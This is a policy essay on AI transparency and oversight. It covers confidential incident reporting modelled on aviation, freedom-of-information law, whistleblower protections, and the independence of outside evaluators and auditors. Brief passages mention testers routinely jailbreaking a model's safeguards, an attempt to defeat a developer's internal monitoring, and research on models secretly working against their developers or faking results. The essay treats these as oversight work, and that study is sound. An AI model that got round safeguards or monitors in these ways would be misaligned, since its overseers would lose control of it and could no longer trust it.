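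The law can make candour less risky without hiding the facts. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports on American air crashes, but nobody can use its findings on the cause of a crash as evidence in a civil suit for damages, so the parties have to prove their case from the underlying facts. A similar rule for independent reports on AI incidents would remove one of the better reasons for withholding them.

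### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so developers should not publish users' conversations. OpenAI made this argument in its copyright dispute with *The New York Times* and other publishers. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that almost all of them had nothing to do with the case. The judge thought that removing identifying details and restricting who could read the conversations would protect users well enough. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

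That order gave the conversations to lawyers and experts, who had to keep them confidential. The public usually needs much less information, such as how many users a company banned for trying to make weapons. Privacy doesn't justify withholding a total like that unless the number is so small that people could work out who was involved. Anthropic has shown that companies can produce useful summaries of conversations. Its Clio tool sorts conversations into topics, removes private details and leaves out topics that too few people have discussed.

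### Confidential reporting in aviation

People who expect punishment or bad headlines have a reason to hide their mistakes. Aviation is a good test of whether secrecy can help, because American pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence for half a century.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what air traffic control had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

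The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports. Anyone who works in aviation can submit one. NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, may call the person who submitted a report to ask questions. They then remove identifying details, alert the authorities to urgent hazards and add many of the reports to a public database.

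The FAA has promised not to use these reports to punish people. A pilot who reports a mistake within ten days can usually also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of it in another way. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The NTSB investigates accidents and publishes what it finds.

NASA has received about two million reports and says that it has never revealed a reporter's identity. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but better aircraft and training also contributed, and nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from the reports. The reports have been useful to outsiders. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, *The Dallas Morning News* searched the database and found several complaints about the aircraft from American pilots, one of whom condemned its manual. The complaints had not led the FAA to ground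 the aircraft, so collecting reports is not enough unless someone acts on them.

Several conditions made the scheme work, and California's confidential reports under SB 53 meet few of them:

| What made it work in aviation | Critical safety incident reports under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Reports go to NASA, which can't punish anyone. | Reports go to a state office that can pass them to other agencies, and the attorney general can sue. |
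| People who report honest mistakes get protection from penalties. | A company gets confidentiality, but no protection from penalties. |
| The people who saw the problem report it themselves. | Companies report. Staff and the public can also do so. |
| Confidentiality covers near misses, and investigators publish their findings on accidents. | Most reportable events have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the reports are confidential. |
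| The public can read individual reports without the names. | The public can expect an anonymised annual summary. |
| Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, so a report without names is hard to trace. | Only a few companies train models this large, so readers could often guess which one was involved. |

Aviation safety systems withhold the identity of whoever made a mistake but publish what happened, whereas SB 53 keeps most details of AI incidents confidential as well. It restricts summaries of internal risk further, to staff with "a specific need to know", according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. Anyone who cites aviation to defend this secrecy should have to explain what would replace aviation's published reports and public investigations.

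A closer copy of aviation's reporting system would let AI engineers report near misses in confidence to a body that can't punish them, while companies would have to answer publicly for serious incidents. It might still get fewer reports than aviation does. Pilots have an unusually strong motive to report hazards because they are on the aircraft, whereas an engineer may never meet anyone harmed by a model.

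Charnock and colleagues see a similar benefit in confidential reviews by outsiders, since a developer may let reviewers see more if it isn't worried about bad publicity. That is a good reason to keep the reviewers' working discussions private, but it doesn't justify hiding that they found a serious problem.

### How freedom-of-information law treats company information

Freedom-of-information laws don't normally apply to private companies, but they do apply to documents that companies give to public bodies. The American and British laws handle these documents very differently.

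Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) protects trade secrets. It also protects commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else and that is privileged or confidential. For decades, courts generally treated mandatory company submissions as confidential only if releasing them would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future.

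The Supreme Court abandoned the competitive-harm test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* in 2019. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received in food stamps. A grocery trade association fought the request and won six to three. The majority held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. It did not decide whether the promise is always necessary. Justice Breyer, writing for the three justices who disagreed, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

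After this ruling, whether the public can see a company's information depends largely on how the company has treated it. An AI developer that has always kept its test results private has a good claim to Exemption 4, however much the public would benefit from reading them, because the exemption doesn't require officials to weigh that benefit.

Requesters can still challenge a refusal by showing that the company has published the information or shared it widely. Agencies must also release any part of a document they can reasonably separate from the exempt part. Since 2016, they have been allowed to withhold information only if they foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects. Courts have disagreed about what this means for business information, but in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests.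 That ruling brings back part of the test the Supreme Court had dropped.

In Britain, section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets public bodies withhold trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to damage someone's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in withholding the information is greater than the public interest in releasing it. A requester can therefore succeed even if they accept that publication would hurt a company.

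Some British exemptions have no public interest test. One covers information from or about the security services. Another covers information that somebody gave in confidence, if they could successfully sue over its release, although a court would consider the public interest when deciding such a case. A company can't create this protection just by stamping "confidential" on a document.

The public-interest test doesn't guarantee disclosure. A requester asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology about ministers' meetings with Amazon over an £8 billion investment. The department released part of the material, and the information regulator upheld its refusal to release the rest (ICO, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)*, 2025). The requester didn't contest the removal of personal data. Accepting such removals is often sensible because it keeps the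 argument on the substance.

A tribunal reached a different result in a case where HMRC, the tax authority, had refused to confirm or deny that it held information about its use of generative AI. Taxpayers had received letters with American spellings and inconsistent reasoning, and suspected AI had helped write them. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request* reports that the tribunal found the public interest in openness outweighed the "speculative" harm HMRC had described. HMRC had to say whether it held the information, and then either release it or give another legal reason for refusing.

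### Requests about AI testing and company agreements

People who have asked governments about AI testing and deals with AI companies have had mixed results, and the simplest questions have worked best. The consultancy Valliance asked what trials the British government had carried out under its memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The government answered that it had carried out none in more than seven months, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026). Releasing that answer harmed no commercial interest, and the public learned more about the agreement from it than from the announcement.

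Requests for routine records have also succeeded, at least partly. The journalist Todd Feathers asked the American standards agency NIST for the agendas and minutes of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which advised on AI testing. The correspondence in *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas* (Feathers, 2024) includes an interim reply with documents attached. In Britain, someone asked who had been invited to the AI Safety Institute's San Francisco conference and what it would cost. The government department DSIT released some of the information within a week (*Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference*, DSIT, 2024).

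Broad requests are easier to refuse. One requester asked a British public body for every current and former agreement with 14 named organisations, including Anthropic and Palantir. The body refused because the search would have cost too much. For central government, the limit is £600, or 24 hours of work under the rules. A request for one agreement with one company over one year would have had a better chance.

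A promise to publish later doesn't always justify a refusal now. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions withheld details of AI tools it intended to add to the government's public register. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) decided that the department could not rely on that intention (*Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*, 2025). A requester who gets a similar answer can ask for the planned publication date and whether the department had already decided to publish when the request arrived.

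The most important American request concerns the White House review of new models. In August 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked for the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal authority for it. The group sued on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). That month the two sides reached an agreement and the group narrowed its request. The administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

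On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director told the group that it was withholding all 30 records it had found (60 pages). Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. Twenty-eight of the records are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government says it derived these names from confidential customer lists.

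Companies usually keep customer lists private, so these lists are the kind of information that *Argus Leader* protects, and Exemption 4 may cover the names. But the government could still publish the number of partners and their industries, which would show the public whether early access goes mainly to banks, hospitals or defence contractors.

### Employees as a source

Staff are often the first to know that a company isn't following its published policy. AI companies have them sign confidentiality agreements, which protect real secrets such as the design of a model. A non-disparagement agreement goes further by barring any criticism of the company.

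In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement itself was meant to be kept secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. No security or trade-secret argument could justify such a broad ban.

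SB 53 prohibits contracts that stop certain employees from giving protected warnings. For a warning to be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the warning contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the warning.

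The act covers only staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another team who notices falsified test results may not qualify. It doesn't cover contractors, although developers often hire outside specialists to attack their models before release. It doesn't cover former staff either, although a company can still sue them or threaten their shares, and they may speak more freely once they no longer depend on the salary. The recommendations that CalMatters reported would cover both contractors and former staff.

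Other laws fill part of the gap. California protects employees in general when they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, but a dangerous decision about AI may be legal. Federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected offence, but not people who give it to a newspaper.

The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees, former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses that might let somebody steal AI technology, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights. Readers can follow the bill, S. 1792, on Congress's website.

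The EU already goes further in protecting whistleblowers. Since August 2026, its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors and former workers, and it can protect people who go to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger.

A reporter can ask any AI company for a blank copy of its exit agreement. Sharing it would reveal no technical secrets, and readers could see whether former staff are free to discuss safety.

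### Obstacles that nobody defends

Some information stays out of public view even though nobody has decided to hide it. In these cases, people have no refusal to appeal against, and often nobody is to blame.

Scrutiny takes time and knowledge that many institutions lack. The Pew Research Center estimated that employment in American newsrooms fell by 26 per cent between 2008 and 2020, and few local papers can spare someone to read a 200-page system card. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had explained technical subjects to legislators. The offices that answer public records requests are short of resources too, and Foster (2026) cites a description of American FOIA offices as "chronically underfunded and historically low-status". A reply that arrives after the vote or the product launch can be as useless as a refusal.

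Public documents can also be hard to use. When Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, its website displayed the pages as images, so readers could not easily download the document or copy its text. One reader used an AI tool to find the underlying PDF. Anthropic may not have intended to make scrutiny harder, but images are difficult to search or to compare with a later version, and the company could publish an ordinary file at no cost.

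Vague wording is harder to challenge. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that in September 2026 the White House asked both companies not to give their latest models to British testers until American officials had reviewed them. The following month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing "the latest generation of models". He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the announcement did not list all the models. The public therefore couldn't tell from it whether the testers had received the disputed Anthropic and OpenAI models. A reporter could have asked whether they had received Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

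### Six questions for judging a refusal

The White House framework is a good test case because the government has in effect redacted every line. The index describes a seven-page Word file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026. The government claims Exemption 1 (classified information), Exemption 3 (information that another law protects) and Exemption 5 (internal deliberations and certain privileged communications).

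| Question | The White House framework |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the refusal match each reason to a particular passage? | No. The index claims three exemptions for the document as a whole. |
| 2. What harm would publication cause, and how? | The government predicts "grave damage to national security". This is plausible for the threshold and the tests, but less so for rules on confidentiality or intellectual property. |
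| 3. Who has already seen the information? | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, so secrecy mainly affects smaller rivals, Congress and the public. |
| 4. Would a smaller secret prevent the harm? | Probably. Officials could black out the threshold or move it to a classified annex. |
| 5. Can anyone independent check the reason? | Yes. A judge can read the document in private and order the release of any part that isn't exempt. |
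| 6. What can the public not judge without it? | Whether the government treats companies equally, and what it may do with a model before release. |

Exemption 1 protects only information that officials have properly classified, and the White House official's comment in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials can classify a document after someone has requested it, but under the 2009 order on classification, a senior official must be personally involved or direct the process. Protect Democracy could ask who classified the framework, when and at what level.

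The Exemption 3 claim relies on a 2015 law about sharing information on cyber threats and defences. Officials wrote the framework themselves, so it is not obvious how that law would cover all seven pages. Exemption 5 protects advice that officials give before a decision, but the White House had announced that the framework was complete. The separate privilege for presidential communications may be a better argument, because it can also cover final documents.

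A coalition of 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked for something close to the narrower secrecy described in question 4. In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, they accepted that there might be good reasons to withhold some portions of the framework, but they wanted its standards, requirements, structure and operational details disclosed.

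On the public evidence, the government has a reasonable case for withholding the threshold and anything that would reveal the classified tests, but it hasn't justified withholding all seven pages. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November, and a judge who reads the document may learn of a danger that outsiders can't see. Until a court rules, a reporter can ask the government for a copy with only the threshold and the tests blacked out or, if it refuses, for the section headings.

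## Relying on outside evaluators and auditors who see more than the public

When a company has a good reason to keep evidence secret, the public can still benefit if someone independent has read it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than two. METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97. People who read only the public version could not have known how close to two the company's estimate was.

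In delegated scrutiny, the public relies on a reviewer who can see what it can't, much as shareholders rely on an accountant to check a company's books. The public then has to judge the reviewer rather than the evidence, and for that it needs to know the conditions under which the reviewer worked.

### Four kinds of outside review

People often call any outside review an audit, although reviews differ greatly in what they can establish:

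| Kind of review | What the reviewer does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Sets the model tasks or attacks its safeguards | What the model did under those conditions | How the company uses the model, and whether it follows its own rules |
| Reviewing a company's report | Reads the company's argument and the evidence for it | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | Whether the evidence is accurate and complete |
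| Auditing compliance | Compares the company's conduct with its safety framework or a legal standard | Whether the company did what it had to do | Whether the framework or standard was strict enough |
| Embedded evaluation | Works inside the company, with access to its staff and systems | How the company trains, uses and monitors its models | Anything the company puts off limits or the team has no time to read |

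METR's *Updates* page lists pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and a three-week attempt with a Redwood Research researcher to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". If Anthropic had left an awkward test result out of the report, they would have had no way to notice. A headline saying that METR had "checked" Anthropic's models could describe either kind of work.

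METR was once wary of the word "audit". Its early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and called for formal arrangements with guaranteed access.

Companies can also define outside review narrowly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety. A reviewer who starts from the company's claims may never look at dangers those claims don't cover.

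### Five questions about any review

A layperson can judge a review without understanding the tests by asking five questions:

1. Who chose the reviewer, and who paid?
2. What could the reviewer see?
3. How long did the reviewer have?
4. Who could edit the findings or block publication?
5. What could the reviewer not examine?

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities often get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

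The third question should also cover how long a period the reviewer could examine, because a reviewer may have months to study data from a very short period. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing *The New York Times*, complained to OpenAI that the company had let METR and Redwood see only one week of data on the Hugging Face attack.

Two reviews show how the answers can differ. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In November 2024, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

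| Question | METR on Anthropic's research | UK institute on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid? | Anthropic invited METR, which took no fee. | The government paid. Anthropic agreed to the tests. |
| What access? | Internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers | The model before its release |
| How long? | 11 weeks | "A limited time period" |
| Who could edit or block? | Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that it had done so. | The detailed terms are not public. |
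| What was left out? | The review concerned the pace of research, not the safeguards on released products. | The testers covered four areas, and only the safeguards built into the model itself. |

METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

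His reason is a good one for withholding methods, but without them readers have to take the conclusion largely on METR's authority. METR reduced this problem by stating at the top of its report that Anthropic had made redactions, and by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Some of the figures that remain public are weaker than others. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gathered these estimates through interviews and informal Slack polls. People are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, so a reporter should attribute the figure to the staff and not present it as METR's measurement.

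The British report contains less about the company but a clearer finding about the product. The institute's testers could routinely get round the model's built-in safeguards, using both public jailbreaks and ones the institute had developed. The institute called its results preliminary and noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models. Anthropic has long since replaced the model, but the report is still a useful example because its findings were unfavourable to the company.

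The institute was publicly funded, so it did not need Anthropic's money, but it still needed Anthropic's permission because it has no power to demand a model. It also belongs to a government department that tries to attract investment from AI companies. Readers therefore have reason to ask the same questions about a government tester as about a private one.

### Do reviewers soften their findings?

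CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors, who want the companies to keep working with them, are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from other evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). She asked what they were not saying so that the companies would let them back in.

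Saurous's testimony is credible because it doesn't flatter his own organisation. It shows that the pressure exists, but not that METR has changed a finding because of it.

There is some evidence that METR resists pressure from the companies it reviews. In May, METR (2026) said that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion about the risks of models automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised the company's use of a staff survey, including its sample size and how it framed the questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

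METR is under less financial pressure than a commercial auditor. Its *Featured Research* page states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But if a company withdraws access to its model, donors can't replace that access, and the evaluator can no longer study the model.

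Pollution control offers better evidence of what happens when companies choose their own inspectors. Highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to commission a yearly environmental audit from an auditor they chose and paid. In 2009, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan began a two-year experiment there with 473 plants.

They left about half the plants under the existing system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other technicians to a random sample of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements. In the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

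Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants they audited then polluted less, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

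The experiment shows how badly a whole profession can perform when its clients pick the inspector, even with a legal limit and a physical measurement. AI evaluators usually have neither. Nobody can return to a model a week later and measure its risk with an instrument, so a softened judgement would be harder to detect. The experiment doesn't show that AI evaluators falsify results, however, and METR takes no fee that a company could withhold.

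The economists also changed several things at once, so random assignment may not have worked without the central fund, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements. A legislature that copied only random assignment might not get the same result.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists fears that AI companies will shop for auditors in the same way, Jefferson Public Radio reports. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. Evaluators would then not need to please a company to earn their next fee, but someone would still have to decide which evaluator reviews which company.

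### What came of the embedded-evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By early December Anthropic had done much more than OpenAI to keep its promise.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator, with its specialist AI business Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators had signed a letter calling for reviewers to control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. According to Tom's Guide, evaluators also argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the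 company they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't meet. Its staff may still do good technical work, but it isn't independent in the way that METR is.

In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

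Other evaluators have less access than METR. SecureBio, which works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier can publish without approval. When Anthropic advertises its outside evaluators, readers can therefore ask how much access each one has and whether it needs approval to publish.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs also argues that large banks get teams of rotating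 examiners, while six people at a frontier developer will spend most of their capacity keeping up with documents. His objection is fair, and METR could answer it by publishing how much it had time to read.

The pledge has produced access, but by early November METR's list of updates included no published assessment from the embedded team. McCandlish explained that METR's November report on Anthropic's research came from an earlier project, so it is not the first result of the pledge.

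OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that their access is nothing like an employee's:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developer. It will publish two reports. It can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.
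- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR had proposed a much broader survey.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will analyse the inner workings of models. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

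The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as a compliance audit would. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its promises under September's White House accord, which includes an outside auditor. That may be fair, but Altman's pledge was stronger. His pledge is best described as not yet kept, since OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans further work with Transluce in early 2027.

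Evaluators also need staff who are willing to talk. Before signing the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but remaining staff may now hesitate to answer evaluators candidly. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, and readers can check whether each report says the developer allowed them.

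### New audit rules and who will see the findings

Voluntary arrangements last only as long as the company wants them to. The Business Times reports that Amodei asked Congress on 30 November to require embedded evaluators by law. States have already started to write rules for auditors, though most of these focus more on who may conduct audits than on who may read them.

| Rule | What it does | Will the public see the findings? |
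|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813, signed in September 2026 | Creates a system for certifying "independent verification organisations", which review AI models for safety risks and recommend remedies | The public will see the certification criteria. A 2025 draft had verifiers send officials combined annual information, not a public report on each company. |
| California's AB 1405, also signed in September 2026 | Creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity | The public will be able to see who is registered. In a 2025 draft, the auditor gave its report to the company it had audited. |
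| Illinois's SB 315 | Requires annual outside audits of large developers from 2028 | Uncertain. Readers should check whether companies must publish the report, a summary or nothing. |
| California's proposals of November 2026 | Would make independent review mandatory, license auditors and consider having the state assign them | Regulators would get unredacted findings. Publication would depend on the bill. |

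Neither Californian law will change much immediately. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, and until 1 December 2027 for what appears to be the auditor registry. In the order, Newsom also asked experts whether the state should require large developers to have verifiers on site, which strongly suggests that SB 813 does not already require it.

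In Illinois, how much the public learns will depend on who receives the auditors' reports. If a company has to publish only the fact that an audit took place, the public will learn little.

The November proposals deal most directly with independence. California could revoke the licence of an auditor that became too close to its clients or lacked technical skill. State officials might also choose which auditor reviews which company, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whose praise appears in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), notes that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors. Those are two of the things the Gujarat experiment changed. The panel seems to expect companies to keep paying, since it proposes to fund public computing with a surcharge on the fees they pay auditors.

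Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to put independent verification into law. A reader can judge the resulting bill by whether it specifies who assigns auditors, who pays them and what they publish. Publication could be limited to the scope of the review, the main findings, any disagreement with the company and the reason for each redaction. None of these would normally help an attacker or a competitor.

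In July, six House members from both parties also proposed a bill requiring the most powerful models to undergo security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Accreditation would keep out unqualified auditors, but a company could still pick the accredited auditor it preferred.

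A legal duty to commission reviews can also make them shallower. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CalMatters that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary testing that companies carry out for show, and thinks strong legal requirements would prevent it. Publishing the results would help with both problems. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work, which would expose superficial reviews.

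### Do mandatory audits favour large firms?

Some audit costs are the same regardless of a company's size. If an audit cost $5 million, it would take 1 per cent of the annual revenue of a developer earning $500 million, but less than 0.01 per cent for one earning $70 billion. California's proposed surcharge would make each audit even more expensive. Small developers might also struggle to find an auditor, because few organisations have the necessary skills and the largest companies already take up much of their time.

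The objection has a political side. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators see the leading companies as trying to set the terms of their own oversight. An audit standard that fits how Anthropic and OpenAI already work would require few changes from them, but a rival with a different method might have to rebuild its procedures to pass.

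Legislators can deal with most of the cost by exempting small companies. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required outside auditors to examine listed companies' financial controls. Small companies complained that the expense was disproportionate, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. SB 53 already applies most of its duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

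Revenue is an imperfect test, though, because a start-up with rich investors can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. California's panel therefore recommended that heavy spending on AI research should be enough for a company to count as a large developer. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, agrees. This would cover some companies with little income, but a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on computing can afford an audit.

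The risk that large companies will shape the standard is harder to remove. It is a reason for the state to draft the standard in public and publish companies' comments, so that smaller rivals can object before the standard takes effect. Leaving audits voluntary wouldn't solve the problem, because the largest developers would then choose both the standard and the auditor.

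## How to make safety information usable by non-specialists

An outside evaluator can confirm a company's claim without making it easier to understand. Few people outside the industry will read the long independent report on the Hugging Face attack, for example. A shorter version would help them only if it kept the parts they need for the decisions they have to make.

### Start with the decision

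| Who is deciding, and what | What the disclosure has to say |
|---|---|
| A parent: whether a child may use a chatbot | What harm children have come to, how the product responds when a child mentions self-harm, and which limits a parent can set |
| An office manager: whether to let an AI agent work unsupervised | How often it breaks rules or fakes results, which files and accounts it can reach, and how to stop it |
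| A resident: whether to object to a data centre | Peak power and water use, who pays for it, and the deadline for objections |
| A voter or legislator's aide: whether to support a bill | The worst harm that could reach people who never use the product, and what the company already does to prevent it |
| Someone an AI system has harmed: whether to complain | Who handles complaints, what evidence they need, and when they will reply |

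A parent, a manager and a voter don't need the model's score on a reasoning test, although a researcher might. The parent and the manager can protect themselves by not using the product, but the voter can't, because a stranger could use the same model to attack a hospital. A disclosure about a severe risk therefore has to tell readers what they could ask a company or a government to do.

### Why disclosure often changes nothing

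*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined 18 American and international policies that require organisations to publish information, such as nutrition labels and school report cards. It found that this information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for.

*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) sets out what has to happen for disclosure to reduce a risk. People must see the information, understand it and use it to make a choice. The company must then notice that people's choices have changed, and respond by making the product safer instead of just making it look safer. The Transparency Policy Project, which the same three researchers run, adds that the information has to become part of people's everyday decisions.

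A system card may not lead users to choose safer products or developers to improve them. Most users never see the card, and those who do may not understand it. Employees may be unable to switch chatbots because their firm has already chosen one. If customers do leave over safety, the developer may think they left because of the price.

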